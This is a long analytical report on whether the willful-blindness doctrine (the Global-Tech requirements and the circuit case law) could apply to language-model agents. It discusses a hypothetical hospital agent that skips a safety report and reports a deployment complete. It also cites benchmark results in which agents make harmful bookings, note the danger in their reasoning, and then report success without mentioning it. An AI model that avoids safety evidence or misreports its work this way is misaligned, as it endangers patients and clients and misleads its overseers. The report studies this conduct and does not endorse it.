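# Can a trained language model deliberately avoid learning of a harm? The second requirement of willful blindness applied to AI

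## The legal test and the system it would be applied to

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine, used mainly in criminal law, that treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. Many statutes punish only people who act "knowingly". Without the doctrine, a courier could avoid conviction under such a statute by never looking inside the parcel. In a typical case from *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022), E pays D to carry a sealed box to F, and D knows that E and F both deal in drugs. A jury that finds D willfully blind may convict D of knowing possession even though D has seen no drugs.

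Judges developed the doctrine of willful blindness for people, and for companies that act through people. Language models now do some of the work in which a person could be willfully blind, which raises the partly legal, partly moral question of whether a model could be too. No settled law covers a model's own state of mind, so the case law can only serve as an analogy, which may not hold.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. An administrator tells the agent to deploy a new emergency triage assistant. While preparing the release, the agent comes across test logs in which the assistant rated several gravely ill patients as low priority. The agent could open a clinical validation report in the same folder with one command, but it releases the assistant without doing so and tells the administrator that the deployment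 is complete. Did the agent deliberately avoid learning that the assistant was unsafe, or did it merely fail to look?

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests nearly this choice. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director deciding whether to launch a triage system. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns none. Before launching, the model may inspect a safety report, sometimes by giving up points, and it sees the finding only if it does. When the report was offered by name, OpenAI's o3 skipped it in slightly more than half of its runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 4%. This was a stylized exercise in which models stated a choice and gave a few sentences of reasons, but operated no real tool. A high skip rate also doesn't establish avoidance in the legal sense, because a model might skip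 the report to save points rather than to avoid knowing what it says.

### Global-Tech and its two requirements

The leading American statement of the test is the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a dispute about deep fryers (opinion published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a "cool-touch" fryer whose outside stays cool during frying. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no US patent markings because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him that the product was a copy. The lawyer missed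 SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam the same month.

SEB eventually sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe. The Court read the statute to require knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam passed on news of a lawsuit. The Court held that willful blindness could fill the gap. It drew two requirements from the decisions of the federal appeals courts:

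1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists (the suspicion requirement).
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of the fact (the deliberate-avoidance requirement).

The vote was 8 to 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never accepted willful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

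The evidence that Pentalpha suspected a patent was circumstantial but fairly extensive. Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that sales of SEB's fryer were growing. It copied the fryer's working parts, which suggested that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for sale abroad usually lack US patent markings. The missing mark on a fryer bought in Hong Kong therefore gave him almost no evidence about whether the design was patented in the US.

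On avoidance, the Court relied most on Sham's failure to tell the lawyer about the copying. The justices could think of no motive for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. When Sham was asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better had he known, he replied only that patent searches are not easy. The Court had no memo in which Sham planned to stay ignorant, so it inferred his purpose from an act that made little sense without it. This method matters for a language model because its motives are at least as hard to observe as Sham's.

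The Court decided only that a jury could have found willful blindness on this evidence. The jury in the case had not been instructed on the Court's new test, and Pentalpha had not challenged the jury instructions in the court of appeals. Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, would have sent the case back so that the lower court could review the trial record.

### Why indifference to a risk was not enough

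The Federal Circuit had ruled against Pentalpha under an easier standard, which required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected both parts of that standard. A known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent while doing nothing, whereas the Court required "active efforts" to avoid knowing.

That second objection applies directly to the hospital agent, which only left a file closed. Pentalpha, by contrast, acted when it briefed a lawyer and left out the one fact that would have sent him to the right patent. According to *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, courts often give no clear answer on whether leaving a file closed can ever satisfy the second requirement.

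The Court wanted its two requirements to keep willful blindness above recklessness and negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures, provides standard definitions of both terms. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. Knowledge of a circumstance ranks above both and means awareness that the circumstance exists.

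All of these could describe some version of the hospital agent, assuming for the sake of argument that a model can be aware of anything. If it had opened the report and then released the assistant, it would have acted with knowledge. If it took the logs as evidence of a real danger and released the assistant anyway, that looks like recklessness, whether or not there was a report in the folder. If it never connected the logs with patient safety, although any careful person would have, that is at most negligence. For willful blindness, the agent must have thought the fault highly probable and acted to avoid learning of it from the report.

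### Two reasons for the doctrine, and a rule without the second requirement

The majority opinion gives two reasons for treating someone who lacks knowledge as if they had it. The traditional reason is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are as blameworthy as people who know. The other is that someone who knows enough to avoid the proof in effect already knows the fact.

Kennedy accepted neither. He objected that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and such a person does not know it. On blame, he compared a lawyer who knowingly lets a client commit perjury with one who avoids finding out that the client is lying, and he thought it far from obvious that the two are equally guilty. Scholars share some of this doubt. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) defends a restricted version of the claim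 that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, but rejects the broad version, which many courts have adopted, because it covers too many cases.

The near-knowledge rationale concerns how much information the agent already had, which can be assessed for the hospital agent without deciding whether it deserves blame. The equal-culpability rationale makes sense only if the agent is the kind of thing that can be blamed, and whether a language model is remains an open question. A person could therefore accept that a model nearly knew of a harm and still think the main moral argument for the doctrine doesn't apply to it.

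Another version of the rule has no avoidance requirement. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Marcus, in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, reports that the drafters wrote the section to deal with what British commentators called willful blindness, in which a person is aware that a fact is probable but does not determine whether it is true. Delaware has enacted the rule almost word for word in the Delaware Code section *Knowledge of high probability* (2025).

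The agent's handling of the unopened report is decisive under the *Global-Tech* formula but would hardly matter under a rule like Delaware's. The whole argument there would be about how strongly the agent suspected a fault and whether it had convinced itself there was none.

Neither text, as written, applies to a language model. The *Model Penal Code* defines an "act" as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) models mathematically what a company knows and applies the model to willful blindness, among other legal standards, but the knower is still the company.

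### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text, called a token, is to follow. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of information and the ability to continue almost any document, but does not prepare it for a particular task.

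Fine-tuning trains the model for its job. In the form that matters most here, fine-tuning by reward, the model attempts a task many times, human raters or automatic graders score the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model can acquire a habit concerning audit reports without anyone writing a rule about them. If attempts that paused to open extra files tended to score lower, the model would become less inclined to open extra files. This inclination is a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. This report uses "learned avoidance" to mean a disposition, produced by training, not to attend to, check or report certain things. Developers normally fix the parameters before release, so the hospital agent would already have its dispositions when it started the job.

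The context changes from moment to moment. It is the text, and in some systems the images, that the model uses as input when it produces its next output. The context can include the user's instructions, documents, and the model's own earlier messages. The model can add to it with a tool call, an output that makes outside software do something, such as open a file or run a search. The software returns the result, which is added to the context. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act.

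*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. Its benchmark tests agents that operate a desktop computer. On each turn, most of the agents receive a screenshot, the web address, a list of the buttons and fields on the page, a text history of the task so far and the two previous screenshots. The agent returns one action, such as a click or some typing, and the software performs it. The text of an email reaches the agent only if the email is on the screen. The software does not send back the reasoning from earlier turns, so an agent could write down a worry on one turn and not see it on the next. The worry would then be missing because of how people designed the loop, not because the model removed it.

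A person can hold a letter without reading it or skim past a paragraph, but a language model processes everything in its context. Once the validation report is there, its text enters the calculation of every later token, though possibly with very little effect on the outcome. A model can therefore leave a document unread only by not bringing it into the context, which for the hospital agent means not making the tool call. However, a model can process a text without noticing what it implies, and may act as if a warning in its context were absent.

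### Not attending, not querying, not reporting

Information about a fault could fail to get through at several points. The model may have the information in its context but give it no weight (not attending). It may leave the information outside its context by not making the tool call or asking the question that would fetch it (not querying). Or it may take the information in but not pass it on (not reporting).

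Zhou and colleagues' tasks show all of these in one setting. In one task, a coworker asks the agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to Mei's client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page mentions the conflict. Where the task led through the decisive page, agents opened it in at least 99.3% of runs, so the facts reached their context. Even so, general-purpose agents built on models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 carried out the harmful booking, or its equivalent in other tasks, in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 and the other proprietary models stayed at or below 3.6%, in some configurations partly because they also left much of the harmless work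 undone.

These numbers fit a model that fails to attend, but they also fit one that does not connect two facts, and only the first could be avoidance. In another version of the task, the researchers tested querying by moving the medical advice to a separate email that the agent did not need to open, to see whether it would look for the advice. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent wrote the conflict into its chain of thought before confirming the booking. Agents that did this often then reported success without mentioning the conflict.

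An agent that has written down the conflict already has the fact, so keeping it from the user is concealment rather than willful blindness. Not querying for the information looks much closer to the deliberate-avoidance requirement, because the agent never receives it. Not attending to the information is harder to classify, because a court would have no outward step to point to.

*Global-Tech* itself complicates this sorting. Pentalpha kept a fact from its lawyer, which looks like a failure to report. It counted as avoidance because a better-informed lawyer would probably have found the patent and told Pentalpha about it. A hospital agent could do the same by asking a human reviewer to approve the release without including the test logs in the request, and the reviewer would report no problem, much as Pentalpha's lawyer did.

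## What courts accept as deliberate avoidance

The Supreme Court required "deliberate actions" in *Global-Tech*, but the judges who apply the test disagree about what counts. The United States has a dozen regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, and each sets the law for trials in its area until the Supreme Court settles a point. The disagreements that matter most for the hospital agent are over whether a person can avoid knowledge without taking any outward step, and whether the person must have wanted ignorance as a defense against prosecution.

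Most of these cases are appeals over jury instructions. The trial judge tells jurors that they may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the jury convicts, and the defendant appeals, arguing that the evidence did not justify the instruction. When an appeals court approves the instruction, it holds only that a reasonable jury could have found deliberate avoidance.

### Outward acts and efforts of will

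Nicholas Janis, a gambler, co-owned a house in a Chicago suburb and rented it to associates of an illegal betting ring, who took bets there by telephone. To convict him of aiding the ring, the jury had to find that he knew what the tenants would use the house for. The house was a short way down a side street off Janis's route to work, and the government pointed out that he could easily have driven past to look. Posner (1990), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Giovanetti*, did not accept this as evidence of avoidance. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to keep himself from finding out. It would have been avoidance if the house had been on his usual route and he had changed that route for fear of what he might see.

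The detour is good evidence partly because it takes time and effort. Posner argued that a landlord who goes to that trouble to avoid seeing his own house shows how much he wants the gambling to go on.

Posner counted mental effort as avoidance as well as outward acts. He described it as "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". He had in mind an earlier defendant who must have believed that some scotch was stolen and resolutely refused to find out. Since Janis had made neither kind of effort, the instruction was a mistake and he got a new trial.

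The Seventh Circuit kept this mental category, which it calls psychological avoidance, but found it hard to apply. In *Carrillo* (2006), which Simons quotes, the judges described cases with outward acts as the easy ones. Without such acts, a court must distinguish a person who suppresses his curiosity from one who never had any, and it generally cannot see whether he became suspicious and then pushed the idea away. In *Tantchev* (2019), the same court said that defendants do not have to be as inquisitive as Curious George, and warned that the line between avoidance and mere indifference, which the law does not punish, is already thin.

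*Tantchev* shows how a court might draw that line anyway. The defendant exported shipping containers that held stolen vehicles, and he testified that he never looked inside. But he did scrutinize goods in another part of his business. The judges thought a jury could infer from this contrast that he left the containers alone on purpose. An investigator could make the same comparison with a language model by checking whether it skips safety reports but opens other files that take no more effort to read.

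In *United States v. Roberto Macias*, Posner (2015) distinguished refusing to learn something from simply not asking about it. Macias moved money from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. He testified that he thought the money came from smuggling people, which he had once done himself, and he never asked. The government argued that he had cut off his curiosity by an effort of will. Posner objected that this phrase sounded like a judge playing psychologist, and admitted that he had used it himself. Macias would have been acting like an ostrich if someone in the cartel had offered to tell him what it smuggled and he had replied that he didn't want to know. Simply not asking was different, and the court ordered a new trial on the drug conspiracy charge.

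Posner allowed that failing to ask questions may sometimes be equivalent to evasive action, when the failure is unnatural because the person is ducking a responsibility or violating a duty. Macias's job was to move money, and he didn't need to know where it came from to do that, so his silence wasn't unnatural.

### When failing to ask is enough

The Seventh Circuit relied on that opening in August 2026. Judge Maldonado's opinion, in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), concerns a chiropractor whose Illinois practice overbilled Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans. One of its products was a pain-relief device that staff stuck to a patient's ear in five to ten minutes. The practice billed it under a code for surgical implants, so a device that cost at most $500 brought in about $6,500 on average. Six employees separately questioned the code.

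Musselman wrote to the manufacturer that she was worried about committing fraud. The manufacturer sent her to a consultant who did work for his company, and the consultant told her the code was correct. A consulting firm and an article from one of her employees had both warned her not to trust sellers on this question, but she never asked Medicare or an independent billing expert.

The judges upheld Musselman's conviction. They wrote that the evidence of psychological avoidance was enough, even if the evidence of outward steps was thin. As the owner who oversaw the billing, she had a heightened obligation to follow up on warning signs, and she left "natural and obvious questions" unasked. Her inquiries didn't protect her, because the steps she avoided taking were what mattered. In the court's view, a person who asks an obviously unreliable source when better ones are available has gone beyond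 recklessness.

The opinion, as reproduced by LAW.co, also suggests some limits on what counts as deliberate avoidance. The court distinguished Musselman from a man who bought a gun without first asking a lawyer whether he legally could. Asking would have been "above-and-beyond behavior". It also distinguished her from a defendant who had made several genuine attempts to confirm the age of someone he was talking to online and had no other way to check. The trial judge in her case had said the instruction was a close call, and the appeals court deferred to him.

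*Musselman* is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's demand for "active efforts". Jurors in Musselman's and Macias's trials also heard that they could not convict someone who merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth", though Posner thought this limit was in tension with the rest of the instruction. Simons thinks *Global-Tech* seems to require affirmative steps, and it troubles him that merely deciding not to inquire could be enough. He concedes that such a defendant has almost always done something else, such as carrying the drugs or filing the false claim, so the law is not punishing a pure omission. The hospital agent also did something else, since it released the triage assistant.

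*Global-Tech* offers some support for the broader view. In a footnote to the opinion, which WIPO reproduces, the Court lists appeals decisions that it says agree on the two requirements. One, from the Eighth Circuit, treats ignorance as deliberate if the defendant had clear warning signs and "intentionally failed to investigate". That would be an odd case to include if the justices thought omissions could never qualify. They probably did not settle the point, since Pentalpha had taken an outward step.

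### The reason for staying ignorant

According to Simons, courts uniformly require that the defendant acted, or refrained from acting, for the purpose of avoiding the truth. Foreseeing his ignorance as a side effect of something else isn't enough. Courts differ on whether he must also have wanted to escape liability, a motive that someone who wants to stay ignorant may not have.

This dispute goes back to *Jewell* (1976), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers Arizona, California and other western states. A man in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, then offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it didn't sound right. Jewell looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, found no drugs and took the job. He had noticed a secret compartment in the trunk but did not try to open it, and it held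 110 pounds of marijuana.

The trial judge told jurors that they could convict Jewell if he was ignorant only because he had "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth", according to 7Sage's *United States v. Jewell*, an edited version of the case for law students. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. It thought Jewell had probably wanted to avoid responsibility if the drugs were discovered, but the jury instruction did not mention that motive. The circuit's judges disagreed for three decades about whether future instructions had to include it.

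The judges settled the question of motive in the case of Carmen Heredia. She was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, with dryer sheets to mask the smell. Heredia admitted that she had come to suspect drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look. She argued that without a motive requirement, the law would punish people who don't investigate because doing so is unsafe.

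Kozinski (2007), writing for the majority in *United States v. Heredia*, said that the word "deliberately" already protects such people. A deliberate action is intentional and fully considered, so a decision made because of coercion, an emergency or a "lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. Otherwise, the defendant's reason did not matter. Kozinski asked whether she had enough information to count as knowing about the drugs, and an innocent reason for not taking the last step would not reduce that information. This argument relies on the near-knowledge rationale for the doctrine, and it will probably not convince anyone who bases the doctrine on equal blame instead.

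Judge Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but thought jurors should have to find that the defendant's motive was to avoid criminal responsibility. He asked whether a man who suspects that his mother has marijuana in her suitcase must search it before carrying it for her. He also noted that FedEx knows some of its packages probably contain drugs but leaves them closed to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. Kozinski replied that when only a few packages among tens of thousands contain drugs, it is not highly probable that any particular one does. But he added that a carrier could be liable for failing to investigate a package that was leaking white powder, presumably even if its motive was to save time.

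Kleinfeld also thought the majority contradicted itself by excusing people who were afraid to investigate while insisting that innocent motives were irrelevant. He preferred the older view of the British scholar Glanville Williams, who applied the doctrine only to a person who avoided final confirmation "because he wanted in the event to be able to deny knowledge".

The majority's position is still the rule in the western states. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the model instruction for its trial judges, jurors may find knowledge if the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and "deliberately avoided learning the truth". They may not find it if she actually believed that the fact was false, or was simply negligent, careless or foolish. According to the accompanying comment, prosecutors don't have to prove that she avoided the truth to give herself a defense.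 A trial judge may, but doesn't have to, tell jurors that a failure to investigate out of concern for safety isn't deliberate.

Simons reports that the First Circuit, in New England, and the Eleventh, in the Southeast, appear to require a particular motive for staying ignorant. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit said that a defendant must have stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if prosecuted. Simons thinks the circuits have moved closer together since *Global-Tech*, where motive was part of the evidence but not one of the listed requirements.

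Prosecutors occasionally find direct evidence of such a motive. In a securities fraud case that Simons describes, a trader named Goffer told a man he was recruiting that the man was better off not knowing where the stock tips came from, because he could then truthfully tell the government he didn't know. More often the jury has to infer the motive, as it did with Pentalpha's chief executive.

### Scholars' versions, with motives and duties

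Legal scholars have proposed definitions that combine these elements differently, and Simons collects several of them. Robin Charlow's definition, among the strictest, requires that a person have very good information that a fact exists, almost believe it, and deliberately avoid learning whether it is true. The person's conscious purpose must be to avoid the criminal liability that knowledge would bring.

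Douglas Husak and Craig Callender require no outward step. A person with a well-founded suspicion need only fail to use reliable, quick and ordinary means of finding out, as long as he also has a conscious desire to remain ignorant in order to avoid blame or liability if he is caught. This motive is wider than Charlow's because "blame" could cover a person who fears only for his job or reputation. Husak and Callender would also punish willfully blind defendants less than knowing ones.

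Alexander Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* instead treats a person as willfully blind if he suspected the fact and breached a duty to inform himself before acting. The person's reason for not asking still matters, but mainly because it affects whether he had a duty to ask. Sarch's examples include a landlord who suspects that a tenant is making drugs but would endanger his own family by investigating, and a parent who leaves an adult child's suspicious package alone to protect their recently repaired relationship.

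Sarch also describes a drug manufacturer that declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would keep an effective drug from many others. The company may be wrong to skip the study, but its decision is nearly justified, so Sarch does not treat it as equal to selling the drug knowing that it will severely harm some people. A hospital in a hurry to release a triage assistant might make the same argument. The argument would be weak if the study were already finished and the agent could open the report with one command.

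Deborah Hellman argues that people who refrain from asking questions out of professional obligation should not count as willfully blind. For example, a lawyer may have doubts about the testimony her client plans to give, or a doctor may wonder whether a patient is reselling prescribed medicine. The *Global-Tech* formula has no explicit exception for them. Simons thinks courts should at least require a culpable decision to remain ignorant, even if they don't require a wish to escape criminal liability.

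Simons mentions a further test, whether the person would have done the same thing with the information. One reason to treat willful blindness like knowledge is that the willfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even if he had known. No one can show Heredia what was in the trunk and repeat the drive, but researchers can put the unread report into a model's context and repeat the decision. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by telling the agent about the danger in one sentence. Far fewer runs then ended in the harmful action, so most of those agents would probably not count as willfully blind under this test.

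### Kennedy's and Simons's objections

Justice Kennedy objected to the doctrine under any of these definitions. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote in his *Global-Tech* dissent, and judges should not extend a statute by analogy. If Congress wants to punish people who avoid knowledge, it can pass a law. He had taken the same position 35 years earlier, as an appeals judge dissenting in *Jewell*. His objection is stronger for a language model, because calling a model willfully blind requires a second analogy, from people to software.

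Kennedy also thought that courts rarely need the doctrine. When a person refuses to confirm what he has good reason to believe, a jury can often conclude that he knew it, because the law does not always require certainty for knowledge. On this approach, the hospital agent's failure to open the validation report would be evidence of what it had already concluded from the test logs, and nobody would have to decide whether leaving a file closed is an act of avoidance.

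Simons accepts the doctrine in principle. He thinks someone who takes a known risk and has a culpable reason for not finding out more can deserve the same punishment as someone who knew. But he criticizes how courts use the doctrine, drawing on research into hundreds of recent cases. Judges almost never define "high probability", and their explanations of deliberate avoidance vary and are often inadequate. When appeals courts find errors in a jury instruction, they almost never reverse the conviction.

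Experiments also suggest that jurors may not be able to apply the doctrine well. In studies that Simons cites, some of which he contributed to, ordinary people could distinguish purposeful from knowing conduct, and reckless from negligent conduct. They could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, and willful blindness is supposed to lie between those two.

Simons therefore wants courts to stop using the doctrine until there is evidence that jurors can apply a narrow and precise version consistently and fairly. If precedent prevents that, he thinks courts should limit the doctrine to people who chose not to investigate in order to escape liability, or for some other highly culpable reason. This is a serious problem for the analogy with AI, because if jurors can't apply the test consistently to other people, they are unlikely to do better with a language model.

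### What each version would require of a model

If the law requires an outward step, the hospital agent has to do more than leave the report closed. It might exclude the validation folder from a file search, or ask a second agent to summarize the release documents without the safety findings. It might also decline an automated prompt to display the report, as if Macias had said that he didn't want to know. The software can log all of these steps, so they would be easier to prove than most human avoidance. Their purpose would still be in doubt, because an agent might exclude a folder just to make the search faster. The evidence would be stronger if the agent used extra commands to work around the report, since that would resemble the landlord's detour.

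If an effort of will is enough to count as deliberate avoidance, the model would need something like normal curiosity and something that suppressed it. Researchers could look for this from outside, as *Tantchev* suggests, by comparing how the model treats worrying files with how it treats ordinary ones. The difficulty the judges faced in *Carrillo* is also a little smaller here, because researchers can read a model's chain of thought and repeat the same choice thousands of times. But neither method shows that anything in the model counts as an effort of will. If the model opens worrying files less often, the cause might be a habit that involves no suppression.

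A motive to escape criminal liability is the hardest element to find in a model, because no one can currently prosecute one. The motive Husak and Callender describe, a wish to avoid blame, applies more easily. A model might leave the report closed because a bad finding would oblige it to stop or would lower its score. If it skips the report only to save points, as may have happened in Tafveez's experiment, its case is closer to FedEx's. On Simons's account of the cases, that isn't deliberate avoidance, because the ignorance is only a side effect. The answer is less clear under *Heredia*. If the test logs were as plain a warning as the leaking powder, a wish to save points might not excuse the model.

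Kozinski's exception for people with no meaningful choice would protect an agent that lacked permission to open the report. It is much less clear whether the exception would also protect an agent whose training had made it very unlikely to open such files. Kozinski was thinking of dangers on a highway, and Kleinfeld complained that he did not know what the phrase meant.

A breached duty would be the easiest element to establish because no one would have to show what the model wanted, but it is hard to say that a model has duties at all. The hospital and its administrator clearly have some, and they might assign the agent to meet them. If they told it only to copy the assistant's files to another server, it would be in roughly Macias's position, with no need to know what the report contained. If they asked it to decide whether the assistant was ready for patients, it would be closer to Musselman.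 An instruction to keep out of confidential patient records would give it a reason not to look, like those of Hellman's lawyer and doctor, but would hardly cover a validation report that the hospital had commissioned for this decision. Even with a clear duty, the agent would be willfully blind only if it had suspected that the assistant was dangerous.

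## What makes avoidance deliberate: four readings

Trial judges give jurors little help with the word "deliberately". English judges treat intent in much the same way. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes Lord Bridge's advice that a judge should not elaborate on what intent means but leave it to "the jury's good sense". Jurors can draw on their own experience of avoiding things on purpose, but that experience may not tell them much about a language model. Applying the deliberate-avoidance requirement to the hospital agent therefore takes an explicit account of what "deliberate" means. At least four are possible, and they run roughly from least to most demanding:

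- **Functional reading:** avoidance is deliberate if the behavior exists because it kept information away.
- **Goal-directed reading:** avoidance is deliberate if it changes at once when its expected consequences change.
- **Intention reading:** avoidance is deliberate only if staying ignorant is itself the represented aim or means.
- **Conscious-choice reading:** avoidance is deliberate only if the agent consciously chooses not to know.

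These are not legal terms. The ideas behind them come mostly from philosophers who were trying to explain purpose and action in general.

### The functional reading

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains what a thing is for by its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and pass on hearts. No one has to want or foresee this. A learned behavior in an animal or a machine can have a function in the same way.

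Suppose the hospital agent learned in training to leave audit reports closed because opening them often led to a cancelled release and a low score. On the functional reading, its avoidance would be deliberate, because leaving the reports closed would have the function of keeping bad findings out of its context. If opening files lowered the score only because it took time, the same habit would have a different function and would not be deliberate. The best evidence would be the developer's training records, and nobody would need to establish what the agent believed or wanted. Millikan is a source for this reading but does not defend it, since she was explaining functions rather than deliberateness.

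The functional reading wrongly counts some reflexes as deliberate avoidance. During sleep the brain damps incoming sounds, presumably because animals that slept through small noises were better rested. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary may be to blame for falling asleep, but he did not deliberately avoid hearing the burglars. The reading also has trouble with Posner's landlord, who changes his route to work to avoid seeing his own house. If he has never done this before, the detour has no history to give it a function. On Millikan's theory, a new act can get its function from the purpose behind it, but then the landlord's purpose makes the detour avoidance.

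### The goal-directed reading

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, if treating it as having them predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. He calls this strategy taking the intentional stance. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win, work out what it ought to believe about the board, and expect it to make a sensible move. On his approach, the hospital agent avoids the report deliberately if the best way to predict it is to treat it as wanting not to know.

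Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a similar idea into a test. An observer guarantees some outcome in advance and checks whether the agent still acts as before. If it changes course, it was acting to bring that outcome about. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin that, in the default version, is always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers trained an agent on that version and then put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

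The functional and goal-directed readings can give different results, as with the agent that ignored the coin. It runs to the right because doing so used to collect coins, so collecting coins is the function of the habit but not the agent's goal. A hospital agent could have a similar habit of skipping any folder labeled "validation", and might keep skipping it even if the folder held only cafeteria menus. The habit might still have the function of keeping the agent from seeing safety findings, but the agent would not be avoiding them in the goal-directed sense.

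Researchers could test for this by offering the agent a small bonus for opening the report. In some runs, they would tell it that the file is unreadable, so opening it would reveal nothing. An agent that only wants to save time should act the same in both cases, while an agent that is avoiding the finding should accept the bonus only when told the file is unreadable.

Ward and colleagues themselves report a case that this reading handles badly. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because its behavior changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally been trying to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with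 C-4 until the user named it, or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Similarly, in the hospital example, a message about a corrupted safety report might change what the agent does simply because it mentions safety.

Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and preferences, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must make the best possible choice after every change to its situation and change course only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these assumptions for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far any language model meets them.

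### The intention reading

G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The hospital agent's single act can be described as leaving a file closed, finishing the job sooner or staying ignorant of the finding. On the intention reading, the agent avoided the finding deliberately only if staying ignorant was part of its reason for leaving the file closed.

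An agent can also have a reason that it doesn't act on. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), held that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. On this view, if the hospital agent had grounds both to save time and to avoid bad news, it acted on whichever caused its choice. Davidson later saw that causation isn't enough. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) retells his example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. It caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Similarly, if researchers traced an unopened report to a model's internal representation of bad news, that wouldn't prove that the model left the report closed in order to avoid the news.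 The representation might instead have disrupted its work.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) adds that an intention is a commitment. Someone who intends a result works out how to achieve it, rejects options that conflict with it, and adjusts if circumstances change. Bratman compares two bomber pilots. One intends to kill schoolchildren to demoralize the enemy, and the other intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that children in the school next door will die. If the children moved to another school, only the first pilot would change his target to follow them.

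Lynch's *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* describes a case where a commitment to ignorance would show up in much the same way. Burke has symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and mostly fatal disease, and he stays away from the doctor. He is willfully ignorant if he stays away because he would rather not know. But if he is too depressed to care, he isn't avoiding the doctor, and he wouldn't resist if his wife insisted on a visit. Similarly, an administrator could offer to paste the validation report into the conversation. An agent committed to staying ignorant would look for a way to decline, as Macias does in Posner's hypothetical when he tells the cartel that he doesn't want to know.

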